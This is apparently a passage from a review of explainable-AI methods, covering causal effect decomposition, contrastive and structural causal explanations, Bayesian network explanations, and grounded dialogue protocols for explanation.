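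For the eighty-year-old, setting the age to 60 and leaving the dose at 50 gives a kidney function of 70, a drug level of 13 and a score of 64. The score is 12 points lower, which is the total effect. Setting the age to 60 while holding the drug level at 15 gives a score of 72, which is 4 points lower. This is the direct effect. The other 8 points are the indirect effect, which goes through kidney function and the drug level.

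Which number to use depends on the purpose. In Pearl's example of a hiring discrimination case, the court wants the direct effect of an applicant's sex, not any effect through qualifications. In another example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The total effect shows how much the drug helps under patients' present habits. To decide whether to encourage aspirin during treatment, doctors need the drug's direct effect both with and without aspirin. The nurse needs the 4 points if she is checking the score's formula, and the 12 if she wants to know how much of the patient's extra risk comes from being older.

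In a linear model such as the hospital program, the direct effect is the same whatever value the intermediate variable is held at, but in a nonlinear model it can depend on that value. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at zero, the level the patient would take without treatment, the treatment has no direct effect. If we hold it at some positive dose, the treatment works. Pearl calls the first a natural direct effect and the second a controlled direct effect. A program that reports how much of an outcome came directly from some cause has to choose one of these, and the user needs to know which.

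### When causes interact

The nurse's 20 points divide neatly because each equation only adds the contributions of its causes. If an equation multiplies its causes, there may be no single correct division. Suppose y = x1 × x2, and the inputs are (1, 1) in one case and (2, 3) in another. The output rises by 5, from 1 to 6.

| Which input changes first | Points credited to x1 | Points credited to x2 |
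|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 4 |
| x2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 2 | 3 |

Changing x1 alone would add 1 point, and changing x2 alone would add 2. The other 2 points appear only when both have changed, so whichever input changes second gets the credit for them. A realistic equation for a drug level would probably divide the dose by the rate at which the kidneys clear the drug, and division also makes the credit depend on the order of the changes.

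Each order corresponds to a reasonable counterfactual question about x1. Raising only x1 in the first case increases the output by 1, while putting only x1 back in the second case lowers it by 3. The average, 2, is a fair way to share the credit, but a user who takes it as a prediction about changing x1 will be wrong in both cases. A program would be more informative if it reported 1 point for x1, 2 for x2 and 2 for their combination.

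The choice also affects how an effect is split into direct and indirect parts. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes a decomposition by the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, using the example of quitting smoking, which can affect heart attacks through high blood pressure or by other routes. They add the "pure" direct effect, calculated with blood pressure as it would have been without quitting, to the "total" indirect effect. This amounts to changing the direct route first, so any interaction between the two routes counts as part of the indirect effect.

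Age and dose also interact in the hospital program, because the alarm sounds only at a score of 60 or more. Suppose the nurse asks why it sounded for the eighty-year-old but not for the sixty-year-old. Giving the older patient the younger one's dose of 40 lowers the score to 68, and giving them the younger one's age instead lowers it to 64, so the alarm still sounds in both cases. It doesn't sound if both are changed, so a program that tested only one change at a time would wrongly report that neither age nor dose made a difference.

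Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, use the same kind of case, an output that is on if either of two inputs is on, to explain why their method averages over orders. Shapley Flow extends SHAP-style attribution from a list of inputs to a causal graph, and assigns credit to the links between variables. To remove a link, the method has the receiving variable keep using the sending variable's value from the comparison case. It then restores the links one at a time, records each change in the output, and averages the changes over only those orders in which an update travels along the graph from cause to effect. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes these as the orders of a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another.

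For the nurse's question about the score, this gives 16 points to the link from drug level to score and 4 to the link from age to score. The links from dose to drug level, from kidney function to drug level, and from age to kidney function get 8 each, which matches her dialogue. Wang and colleagues require that wherever one cuts the graph between its sources and output, the credits on the cut links add up to the whole difference. A cut next to the score crosses links worth 16 and 4, and a cut next to age and dose crosses links worth 4, 8 and 8, so both total 20. Each further "why?" in effect moves the cut one step back toward the sources.

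Methods that give credit to variables must choose between these cuts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and these affect whether the pavement is wet. A model uses the sprinkler and the wetness to predict whether the pavement is slippery. An attribution that ignores the graph gives the season no credit. One causal alternative gives the season all the credit, and another splits the credit between the season and the variables it affects. Shapley Flow avoids this choice by giving credit to links, but it needs someone to supply the causal graph. It is also the unique solution only if one accepts its rules for sharing credit, including the averaging.

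### Contrast built into the definition of a cause

The nurse supplied a complete second case for comparison. Miller also covers questions that don't include a second case, using structural causal models to define which causes a contrastive answer should cite. He builds on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an "actual cause". A set of variable values is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions. First, the values and the event both occurred. Second, changing those values while holding some other variables at their actual values would have prevented the event. Third, no smaller set of values meets the first two conditions.

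Miller's contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables. One value helped cause what happened, and the other would have helped cause the alternative. The two values must differ, which is Lipton's condition expressed in terms of the model.

Miller's example is a program that identifies small creatures from features such as their legs and wings. If someone asks why it labelled an image a bee rather than a fly, the answer leaves out what the two have in common, as with the crow and the magpie. Miller adds that a person who knew only that the creature had four wings, while a fly has two, could still answer well. He uses this to argue against treating the question as "why a bee, and why not a fly?", which would require all the causes of both.

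When the nurse compares two real patients, the program has both sets of values on record. If she asks why the alarm sounded rather than staying silent, the program has to find a situation in which the alarm would have stayed silent, and there are many. With everything else upstream unchanged, a drug level below 11 would have kept it silent, and so would a kidney function above 90. Either variable satisfies the definition, which includes no criterion for choosing the one more useful to her.

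When the two cases are real, they can also come from different versions of a program, and the cause of their different outputs may then be a changed equation. If a patient's score rose overnight but the record stayed the same, comparing the inputs would show no difference. Under Miller's general definition, the program could cite the new equation as the cause.

He also makes an explanation depend on what the person already knows. He represents this as the set of situations the person still considers possible, and a good explanation rules some of them out. In one example, a second program checks the identification against a human's label, and passes the image if either is missing. An unlabelled picture shows a spider with seven legs, which the first program cannot identify, so the check passes. One explanation cites the missing identification and the missing label, and another cites the seven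 legs and the missing label. Either explanation is shorter for someone who already knows there is no label.

Both explanations satisfy the definition, although the seven legs are one step further back in the causal chain than the missing identification. The definition therefore doesn't specify how far back an answer should go. A step-by-step dialogue can give the nearest cause and let the user ask for the next, so this doesn't have to be decided in advance.

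Miller concedes that it is hard to show that any definition of contrastive cause is correct, but he proves that his definitions are consistent with each other and with several principles from philosophy. The definitions identify causes but don't measure how much each one contributes. For the nurse's first question, they would identify drug level and age, but not their contributions of 16 and 4 points.

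### Because, although and mostly

Zečević and colleagues answer repeated why questions with an algorithm called Structural Causal Explanation (SCE). Its inputs are a question like the doctor's about Hans's mobility, a causal model, and a data set that supplies the averages for comparison. From the causal model, SCE needs only a number for each link. The number's sign shows whether the effect is positive or negative, and its size shows how strong the effect is.

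SCE applies three rules to the direct causes of the variable in question.

| Rule | When it applies to a cause | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation | Its difference from the average pushes the effect in the direction the effect actually went | "because of" |
| Inhibition | Its difference from the average pushes the effect the other way | "although" |
| Preference | Its link is the strongest of several | "mostly" |

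The rules are easiest to follow in *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025), which restates them. The original paper's formulas, read literally, would classify Hans's age under "although", which contradicts that paper's own worked example.

For Hans, SCE starts with the link from health to mobility. The link is positive and both values are below average, so his mobility is bad because of his health. SCE then applies the same rules to health, which has two direct causes, age and food. Age has a negative effect on health, and Hans's age is above average while his health is below average, so SCE uses "because" for age too. Good food has a positive effect, but Hans's health is bad despite it, so SCE uses "although" for food. It adds "mostly" to age, which has the stronger link. SCE continues through the causes of each cause until it reaches variables with no causes, then combines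 the results into one sentence.

In the causal model, Hans's age also improves his food habits, but the answer leaves this out because SCE does not repeat a cause it has already given. Zečević and colleagues regard the repetition as redundant, since age and food have both already appeared as causes of health. The omission shortens the sentence but hides that age affects health by two routes that work in opposite directions. In the hospital program, the same rule would apparently drop the link from age to low kidney function, which raised age's share from 4 points to 12, because age has already appeared as a cause of the score.

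"Mostly" can also mislead, because the preference rule compares the strengths of the links and ignores how far each cause is from its average. Suppose the averages in the hospital's data equal the sixty-year-old's values. The coefficients for the drug level are 0.2 for dose and −0.1 for kidney function, so SCE would give the high dose as the main reason, even though dose and kidney function each raised the drug level by 2. If the hospital recorded doses in units one-tenth the size, the dose's coefficient would fall to 0.02, and SCE would give kidney function as the main reason for the same patient.

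SCE can run on any causal graph, including one that another program has inferred from data. Zečević and colleagues tried this with NOTEARS, a graph-learning method. The learned graph had an extra link from age to mobility and the wrong sign on the link from food to health. In the resulting explanation, Hans's bad health was due mostly to his good food habits. They present this as a strength, because a doctor could see from one sentence that the program had learned something false. This error was easy to notice because everybody knows that good food doesn't ruin people's health, but an error in a less familiar subject would be harder to notice. Checking whether a model is right is a separate problem from reading answers out of it.

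The paper includes a survey of 22 people, who answered questions about which things cause which in four everyday examples. The researchers built causal graphs from their answers. The graphs fell into a few clusters and varied more when there were more variables. SCE's explanations from these graphs were closer to the expected ones than its explanations from the learned graphs, but the survey did not test whether the explanations helped anyone. Some participants also described loops, such as treatment that speeds recovery, which in turn reduces the need for treatment. The algorithm's recursion only works without loops, so it could not have explained a causal model with them.

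### Causes that go back in time

One way to deal with such loops is to treat the same variable at different times as separate variables. This year's treatment can affect next year's recovery, which can affect the treatment after that. Dhami and Kersting extend SCE to such models. In their version of the Hans example, his health this year depends on his age and food this year and on his health last year. The simulated data covers 10,000 patients over 50 time steps.

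Repeated why questions can now go back through every step, and many of the answers will be the same. For example, Hans's health is bad partly because it was bad last year, and it was bad last year partly because it was bad the year before. The extended algorithm therefore stops at a set depth. It can also keep only links above a chosen strength, or only a chosen number of the strongest links. If the same pattern holds for several years in a row, the algorithm gives one summary, for example that Hans's health has been below average for the last two years for the same reasons.

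SCE puts its whole answer into one nested sentence, which becomes confusing as the number of causes grows. The extension stores the answer as a tree, with the original question at the top and the causes of each variable below it. It then writes a separate sentence for each variable it explains. Together, these sentences come close to recording every step-by-step conversation the user could have, although the program presents them all at once instead of waiting for the next "why?".

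The tree can also run forwards from a variable to its effects, which is useful for explaining actions. Dhami and Kersting demonstrate this with a simple game in which a character collects coins and can defeat an enemy after picking up a power-up. They recorded 500 games played by a character programmed to go after the enemy, and used statistical methods to infer separate causal graphs for different situations, depending for example on whether the enemy still existed. The program can then explain why the character is heading for the enemy, using either what led to the move or what the move is likely to affect. The forward-looking answer is a long list of positive and negative effects on variables, and it doesn't identify which of these effects the character was after.

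They assume for the demonstration that the inferred graphs are causal. The extension also relies on linear models, as SCE does, and they report no test with users.

### Explaining what a game-playing agent does

Madumal, Miller and colleagues had earlier tested forward-looking explanations on people. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), they describe action influence models for agents trained by reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions work best. The agents they explain are "model-free", meaning they learn what to do without learning a model of how their surroundings work, so the action influence model is a reconstructed causal model.

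Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The structural causal model has four actions and nine variables, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. Each link between variables belongs to an action. For example, the number of army units depends on supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains units. The researchers drew the links by hand, then used regression to learn the equations from recordings of the agent's play.

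To explain why the agent took an action, the program follows the causal chain from that action to the variables that bring reward. For example, building a supply depot gives the agent more depots, which allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program gives only the first and last links, since the whole chain might overwhelm the user. The explanation gives the purpose of an action, as MYCIN's answers to WHY do, rather than the causes of an outcome, which the nurse asks about.

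For a "why not" question, the program compares the causal chain of the action the agent took with that of the action the user expected. In the paper's example, the user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and the model calculates that building barracks would be the best choice if the agent had three. The numbers of army units and of units and buildings destroyed are the same in both situations, so the program leaves them out of the contrast. It replies that the agent built the supply depot to have more of them, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

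Since the agent does not use this model, the researchers checked whether the model could predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, its predictions were 94.7% accurate for StarCraft II. In five other test environments, the best accuracy ranged from 56.9% to 86.0%. But accurate predictions don't establish that the agent acted for the reason given in the explanation. An agent that had learned to build depots at certain moments could have produced the same actions.

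In the user study, 120 people recruited online watched clips of the agent playing. They were divided evenly into four groups:

- one saw no explanations;
- one got explanations that named a relevant variable the action was likely to increase;
- one got explanations from the action influence model;
- one got a more detailed version of those causal explanations.

After each of five clips, participants who received explanations could choose an action and ask why the agent had or had not taken it. The answer came as text with a diagram of the relevant part of the graph. Participants then did a simulation task, in which they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

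| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant-variable explanations | 8.97 |
| No explanations | 8.53 |

The group with the simpler causal explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The group with the detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either. A participant who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people learned very little about what the agent would do from watching the clips alone. Participants given causal explanations still missed many of the predictions.

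This is reasonably good evidence that a short causal chain from action to goal helps people predict what an agent will do. The relevant-variable group also saw a diagram, so having a diagram is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the study used one agent in one simplified game. Madumal and colleagues also found no significant effect on trust, and people given causal explanations did not rate their understanding significantly higher than the other groups did.

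The study also doesn't test step-by-step questioning. Participants could ask about several actions, but they couldn't ask why a variable in an answer had its value. Among participants who got the simpler causal explanations, the number of questions they asked did not correlate significantly with their scores (p = 0.33). This is weak evidence about whether asking more would help, because the group had only 30 people and each chose how many questions to ask.

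### Causes as arguments for and against

All these methods need a way to present a causal link to someone who won't read the equation. *Explaining Causal Models with Argumentation* (Rago, Baroni and Toni, 2022) presents each link as an argument for or against a value. The method takes the actual inputs and tests what would happen if one direct cause changed while everything else stayed the same. The cause supports its effect if raising it can never lower the effect and lowering it can never raise the effect. It attacks the effect if raising it can never raise the effect and lowering it can never lower the effect. In either case, at least one possible change to the cause must change the effect.

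In the hospital program, dose supports a high drug level and kidney function attacks it. Age attacks kidney function, so it indirectly favours a high drug level. A nurse could follow this explanation without arithmetic, but she could not learn from it that age accounts for more of the difference than dose.

Rago and colleagues give the example of a group of people deciding whether to enter a pizzeria. They go in if it seems properly Italian, which to them means that the menu spells "margherita" correctly and no pizza has pineapple on it. When both conditions hold, the correct spelling supports the belief that the place is Italian, pineapple attacks it, and the belief supports going in. Including the belief makes the explanation easier to understand. Without it, someone would hear only that the group went in because there was no pineapple.

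Which factors count as arguments depends on the case. If the spelling is correct but there is pineapple, the spelling no longer counts as a support, because changing it would make no difference. If the spelling is wrong and there is pineapple, fixing only one of them would not make the place seem Italian. Neither then counts as an argument, so a user who asks why the place doesn't seem Italian gets no reason, although there are two.

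Rago and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover cases where several variables have to change together. The hospital alarm is such a case if the program considers only the two patients' ages and doses. Among other properties, the researchers prove that a given model and input always produce the same arguments and that no cause both supports and attacks the same effect. Both properties should help avoid confusing users, but the researchers left user studies to future work.

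## How do the answers change when the model deals in probabilities?

The hospital program always computes the same risk score from the same age and dose. But many real causes only make their effects more likely, and a Bayesian network is a common way to model them. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, define such a network as a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents, which are the variables whose arrows point to it. Together, these distributions give the probability of every combination of values, so a program can use the observed values of some variables to compute probabilities for the rest.

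The arrows in a Bayesian network don't have to be causal. *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) points out that when a network is learned from data, people usually read its arrows as statistical dependence only. Suppose a network has an arrow from a machine fault to a warning light. A developer could reverse the arrow and adjust the distributions so that every probability stayed the same. The two networks would differ only in what they predict about interventions. If somebody turns on the light by pressing a test button, the first network implies that the probability of a fault is unchanged, while the second implies that it rises. A user should therefore read the arrows as causal only if the builder had grounds for their direction, such as experiments or knowledge of the machine, beyond a good fit to the data.

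### A fault, a storm and a warning

Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of a fault and there is an independent 10% chance of a storm. A warning sounds if either occurs. The network has causal arrows from fault to warning and from storm to warning.

| Fault | Storm | Warning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | sounds | 0.01 |
| yes | no | sounds | 0.09 |
| no | yes | sounds | 0.09 |
| no | no | silent | 0.81 |

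When the warning sounds, it rules out the last row. The other three rows add up to 0.19, and the two with a fault add up to 0.10, so the probability of a fault is now 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If the user then learns that there is a storm, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of a fault returns to 10% (0.01/0.10). If they had learned instead that there was no storm, a fault would have been certain.

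The first change goes against an arrow, from the warning back to the fault. The second goes from the storm to the fault, although no arrow joins them. The second is called explaining away, because one cause accounts for the evidence and so removes a reason to believe in the other.

"Why do you believe there is a fault?" and "What caused the fault?" therefore need different answers. The answer to the first is the warning. The second has no answer in the network, because the fault has no parents. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says that it rained last night and, when asked why, replies that the grass is wet. The wet grass is evidence of the rain but not its cause. A program asked only "why?" should state which question it is answering, as MYCIN did.

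When the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 53%, the reply should give the warning as evidence and mention that a storm could also have set it off. If the user asks why the warning counts as evidence, the program can reply that the warning always sounds when there is a fault, but only 10% of the time when there isn't.

The drop back to 10% is harder to explain. "Because there is a storm" would misleadingly suggest that storms prevent faults. The system has to mention both observations and explain that the storm is enough to account for the warning, so the warning no longer makes a fault more likely. It should also say that a fault is still possible, at the original 10% probability. A program that only traced causes backwards, as in a structural causal model, could not give this answer, because no chain of parents leads from the fault to the storm.

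### Reasoning, model and evidence

Yuan and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing explanation in Bayesian networks into three tasks. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the program got from the observations to its result, such as the 53%. Explaining the model means showing what the network contains, such as the 10% probability of storms. Explaining the evidence means finding what would account for an observation, such as the warning.

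Their own method is for the third task. It scores each possible explanation by how many times more probable the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. For the warning, "there is a fault" and "there is a storm" each score 10, but "there is a fault and a storm" scores only 5.5, so the method would give one cause rather than both. If the user already knows about the storm, a conditional version of the score gives the fault a 1, which means adding it explains nothing more. This is a sensible way to keep answers short, but a user who wants to know where the 53% came from needs an explanation of the reasoning.

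### Micro explanations

Sember and Zukerman (2013), in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, a paper that dates from 1989, explain a change of belief at a single variable. They call this a micro explanation, as opposed to a macro explanation, which outlines the reasoning over a path or the whole network. They use a formula from Pearl:

belief = α × causal support × evidential support

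Causal support for a variable comes from its causes, and evidential support comes from its effects. The number α scales the results so that the beliefs in all the variable's possible values add up to 1.

In the example, the causal support is always 0.1 for a fault and 0.9 for no fault. When the warning sounds, the evidential support is 1 for a fault and 0.1 for no fault. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 for a fault and 0.09 for no fault, which scale to 53% and 47%. When the user learns about the storm, the evidential support becomes equal for both, and the belief in a fault returns to 10%. A program could tell the user that only the evidential support changed, which would help keep them from thinking the storm had made the machine more reliable.

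Sember and Zukerman also consider what the user is likely to expect. If the causal support for a hypothesis rises, the user will probably expect the belief in it to rise too. When this happens, one sentence is enough. But with three or more competing hypotheses, the belief can fall instead. In their example, the evidential support stays fixed while the causal support changes:

| Hypothesis | Causal support | Evidential support | Belief |
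|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.452 → 0.429 |
| Second | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.543 → 0.568 |
| Third | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.005 → 0.003 |

The explanation starts with the third hypothesis. The evidence against it is so strong that only the other two really compete. Causal support rose by 10% for the first and by over 20% for the second, so the first became less likely relative to the second. If the evidence against the third hypothesis is weaker, the program temporarily rules it out, explains the competition between the other two, and then brings it back to explain why the result was less extreme.

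They admit that these explanations are "concocted", because they focus on one aspect of the calculation and leave out others. They also write that users with varied knowledge of probability seemed satisfied, but they give no data, and the program was at an early stage. Micro explanations would suit a step-by-step dialogue because each covers a single variable, but the paper does not describe such a dialogue.

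### Factor arguments

A user who wants to know how an observation affected a distant variable needs an explanation of the whole path between them. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) introduced factor arguments for this purpose. A factor argument is a path, or several combined paths, by which observations affect the variable of interest, called the target. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) developed the method and tested it on people.

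The program first finds every path from an observation to the target that doesn't pass through anything twice. Paths can go along the arrows or against them. It then calculates each path's effect, which is how strongly the path favours each value of the target. It does this one probability table at a time, combining the table with the result of the previous step and dividing out what the table would have implied anyway.

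Next, the program tests whether it can present the paths separately. Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives their combined effect. Suppose C is true only if A and B are both true. Learning that A is true favours C by 3 to 1, and so does learning that B is true. Multiplying gives 9 to 1, but A and B together make C certain, so the program has to present them as one argument. In practice, the program treats arguments as independent if the difference is below a set threshold.

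The fault and the storm also fail this test. According to the published formula, the warning alone favours a fault by 2 to 1, the storm alone has no effect, and the warning and the storm together have no effect. If the program presented the warning as a separate argument, the user would think that it still pointed to a fault.

The 2 to 1 figure is inaccurate. It should be 10 to 1, but the formula treats storm and no storm as equally likely when it considers the warning alone. Using 2 to 1 would put the probability of a fault at 18% instead of 53%. Sevilla and colleagues describe their definition of a step's effect as purely heuristic, and they compared its results with those of a standard inference algorithm on seven networks of up to 37 variables. The average error in the probabilities was between 0.07 and 0.14, although the rank correlation was at least 0.92. The method tended to overstate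 the strength of arguments, whereas in this example it understates it. A text based on the method can therefore identify the right observations and still mislead the user about how much they matter.

The program then orders the arguments by strength, which is the logarithm of how strongly an argument favours one value of the target over the others. Strength is positive for arguments that support that value and negative for arguments against it. The program usually shows only the strongest few.

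Finally, it uses templates to put each step into words. It writes "causes" for a step along an arrow and "is evidence that" for a step against one, and adds a word such as "strongly" or "weakly" to show the size of the change. The main example uses ASIA, a small demonstration network about lung disease, and a patient who has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. The generated explanation is that the X-ray makes "tuberculosis or cancer" strongly more likely, and that this, combined with the absence of tuberculosis, makes lung cancer strongly more likely.

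The word "causes" can mislead. One of Sevilla's texts goes from a patient's bronchitis to the conclusion that the patient smokes, and then to the claim that the smoking "causes that the patient has lung cancer", with "weak inference" in brackets, although nobody has observed either the smoking or the cancer. In a network learned from data, the arrow might not represent a causal relation at all.

For explaining away, the program has a contrastive template that first states what an observation would usually imply and then what the other cause changes. This suits the storm example well, because the user learns why the warning pointed to a fault before learning why it no longer does.

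### What people made of factor arguments

Sevilla and colleagues compared factor arguments with two alternatives on the ASIA network, a medical example. The baseline only described how the target's probability had changed. The other, an existing method called incremental explanation, listed which important observations supported the change and which did not. All three came with pictures of the network. The participants were 25 of the researchers' professional contacts, who worked in computer science or engineering rather than medicine. The researchers excluded four for misunderstanding the task or rushing.

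Each participant saw two of three scenarios and rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand how and why the probabilities changed | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for the most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The advantage in understanding was statistically significant against both alternatives, but the small advantage in ease over the baseline was not. The test on the votes treated all 41 as independent, although they came from only 21 people, so its p-value of 0.00002 is probably too small. The preference is still large enough to take seriously. However, participants rated their own understanding and did no simulation task, so the study can't establish that they understood the network better. It also used the direct template, so it provides no evidence about the contrastive one,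 whose wording seems best for explaining away.

Babakov and colleagues showed factor arguments to 124 people from the general public and analysed the answers of 88. After a short introduction, 85% of those who took a quiz knew that an X-ray result could change the probabilities of other variables against the direction of the arrows. This is encouraging, although the introduction had just taught them this. Participants then saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Most agreed that the explanation helped them understand and increased their trust. The study had no comparison group and excluded people who scored below 4 out of 5 on the quiz.

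The comments are more useful for designing a dialogue, because they raise questions and requests that a single text can't respond to. Some participants asked where the initial probabilities came from, which is a question about the model. Others asked why the program had grouped certain observations together. Some were confused because the text described a small change at one step, while the picture showed the much larger change produced by all the evidence. Several wanted to alter the evidence and see what happened.

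### Systems that let the user ask again

An early system, NAG, let users explore a Bayesian network in this way. *Exploratory Interaction with a Bayesian Argumentation System* (Zukerman, McConachy and colleagues, 1999) describes how NAG argues for a conclusion and then lets the user question the argument. The user can ask it to argue for or against one of the statements, include or leave out a statement, or consider a hypothetical change in belief.

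In the sample conversation, NAG generates an argument that a character called Itchy probably didn't murder Scratchy, partly because only one person was outside Scratchy's window. The user asks for support for that statement, which is very close to asking "why do you believe this?" again, and NAG replies that there was a single set of footprints. The user then asks what would follow if there were an even chance that Itchy had been outside the window, and the argument for his innocence becomes much weaker.

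NAG is designed to produce arguments that are persuasive as well as correct. It has one network for its own understanding of the case and another for the user's beliefs, and it looks for an argument that works in both. This should make the replies easier to accept, but a user who wants a neutral account of the evidence has to ask for the other side. In *Towards the Generation of Rebuttals in a Bayesian Argumentation System*, Jitnah, Zukerman and colleagues extended the system to answer a user's objections.

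*BayesL* (2025) provides a formal language for querying a Bayesian network. A user can ask how likely a cause is given an effect, or whether a result would still hold if one entry in a probability table were different. It answers precise queries but does not hold a conversation. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a program that converses with patients, but the program asks the questions. A Bayesian module chooses what to ask and updates the probabilities of different diseases, while a language model handles only the wording. The module records its decisions in an auditable trace, which would be a good basis for answering the user's own questions.

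*An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios* (Keppens, 2026) comes closest to a step-by-step dialogue. Keppens gives the language model GPT-5.4 a Bayesian network about a crime and lets the user ask follow-up questions. The dialogue is about the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true. For the warning and the fault, the ratio is 10, and it falls to 1 once the user knows about the storm.

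When GPT-5.4 had to calculate the ratio itself, it was often right but sometimes made serious errors. In one network, the correct ratio was about 18, but in nearly half of 100 runs the model gave about 390 because it ignored an earlier observation. A typical explanation from these runs gave a false reason for treating that observation as irrelevant. When Keppens supplied the exact probabilities and the ratio, the model reported the right ratio in every run. The prompt contained the answer, so this is a modest result, but it supports doing the calculation outside the language model.

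Another of his networks has the same pattern as the storm. After a jury finds a defendant not guilty, a juror learns that the defendant has previous convictions. In this network, the convictions make guilt less likely, with a ratio of 0.66. An innocent person is unlikely to face hard evidence, so previous convictions help explain why the police charged them. GPT-5.4's first explanation mostly restated the probabilities, but it gave the real reason when the user objected that the result was counterintuitive. It often gave this reason without being challenged when Keppens supplied partial results from the network's calculation, which show how neighbouring variables affect one another.

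This suggests that a follow-up question can reveal a reason missing from the first answer. However, Keppens tested only four small networks and no users, and he counted errors only in the ratio, not in the explanations or the replies to follow-up questions.

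## What moves make up an explanation conversation?

In one of Keppens's tests, GPT-5.4 gave the real reason for a result only when the user objected that the result was counterintuitive. Objecting is a different move from asking "why?" again, and a developer has to decide whether users can object and how the program may respond. A dialogue protocol sets these rules in advance by listing the states a conversation can be in, such as "question asked" or "explanation given", and the moves each side may make in each state.

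MYCIN's protocol was tiny. Neither WHY nor HOW let the doctor disagree, ask what a term meant, or say that the answer was clear.

### An ideal conversation and 398 real ones

*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises an idealised account of these conversations by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. One person asks for an explanation and the other gives it. An examination then tests whether the listener has understood. Suppose the hospital program has told a nurse that the drug level is 15 because the dose is 50 and the kidney function is 50. It might then ask her what would happen to the drug level if the patient's kidneys worked better. If she wrongly said it would rise, the explanation would have failed, and the program would have to try another.

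Madumal and colleagues object that such accounts are mostly conceptual and have not been tested against real conversations. They built their own protocol from 398 explanation dialogues in 20 transcripts. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, identifies the six sources.

| Source | Dialogues |
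|---|---|
| Interviews in which one journalist questions different people | 88 |
| Interviews in which different journalists question Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister | 30 |
| Judges questioning chatbots in a 2016 contest, the Loebner Prize | 68 |
| The chatbot Eliza questioning people | 17 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on the website Reddit | 50 |
| Hearings of the US Supreme Court | 145 |

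The researchers labelled each short passage by its function, for example as a why question, an explanation or a counterargument. They then grouped related labels and worked out which moves follow which. They distinguished why questions, which ask for a contrast, from how questions, which ask for a causal chain. The most common kind of question was a third type, "what", which included questions beginning with words such as "which", "do" or "is".

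The resulting protocol has one part for explaining and another for arguing.

| State | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| Start | The questioner asks something, or the explainer volunteers an explanation |
| Question asked | The explainer answers, or asks what the questioner means |
| Explanation given | The questioner accepts it, asks a follow-up question, or starts an argument |
| Follow-up asked | The explainer explains further |
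| Argument made | The explainer concedes, gives a counterargument, or explains further |

A follow-up question leads to another explanation, and this can repeat many times. The exchange counts as one dialogue as long as the questions concern the original topic, and a question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

A follow-up is a request for more information about an explanation, while a challenge is an objection to it. If the nurse asks why kidney function is 50, the program can give the cause. If she says that kidneys don't decline that way, repeating the cause would ignore her point. Her challenge opens an argument inside the explanation dialogue, and the explanation can resume once the argument ends. An argument can end on a counterargument, so the two sides don't have to agree before moving on.

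To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play Ticket to Ride, a computer game in which players compete to build train routes. Software predicted an opponent's plans from the opponent's eye movements and earlier moves, and the player could discuss the predictions in a chat window. Players did not know that a researcher was writing the software's messages. In one conversation, the researcher predicted that the opponent would extend a route to Kansas City. The player asked a follow-up question, whether the opponent was going to Pittsburgh, and got a further prediction. The player challenged that prediction by writing that the opponent was going to El Paso. The researcher agreed because the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

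Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, the moves overlapped, for example when a player asked a follow-up and then objected before getting a reply. This is only modest support for the protocol, because the hidden researcher kept to it, so half of each dialogue fitted by design, and because it lets the questioner do almost anything sensible after an explanation. The test does show that people will argue with what they take to be a program, which they rarely did in the chatbot transcripts. It didn't measure whether they understood the predictions any better.

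The protocol differs from Walton's model mainly in that it has no examination. The closest thing to one is the listener's affirmation, such as "I see". Leaving it out is closer to how people talk, since in five of the six types of dialogue the most common ending was an explanation, with no check afterwards. Madumal and colleagues also consider the protocol's loops an advance on Walton's model, which they think has none.

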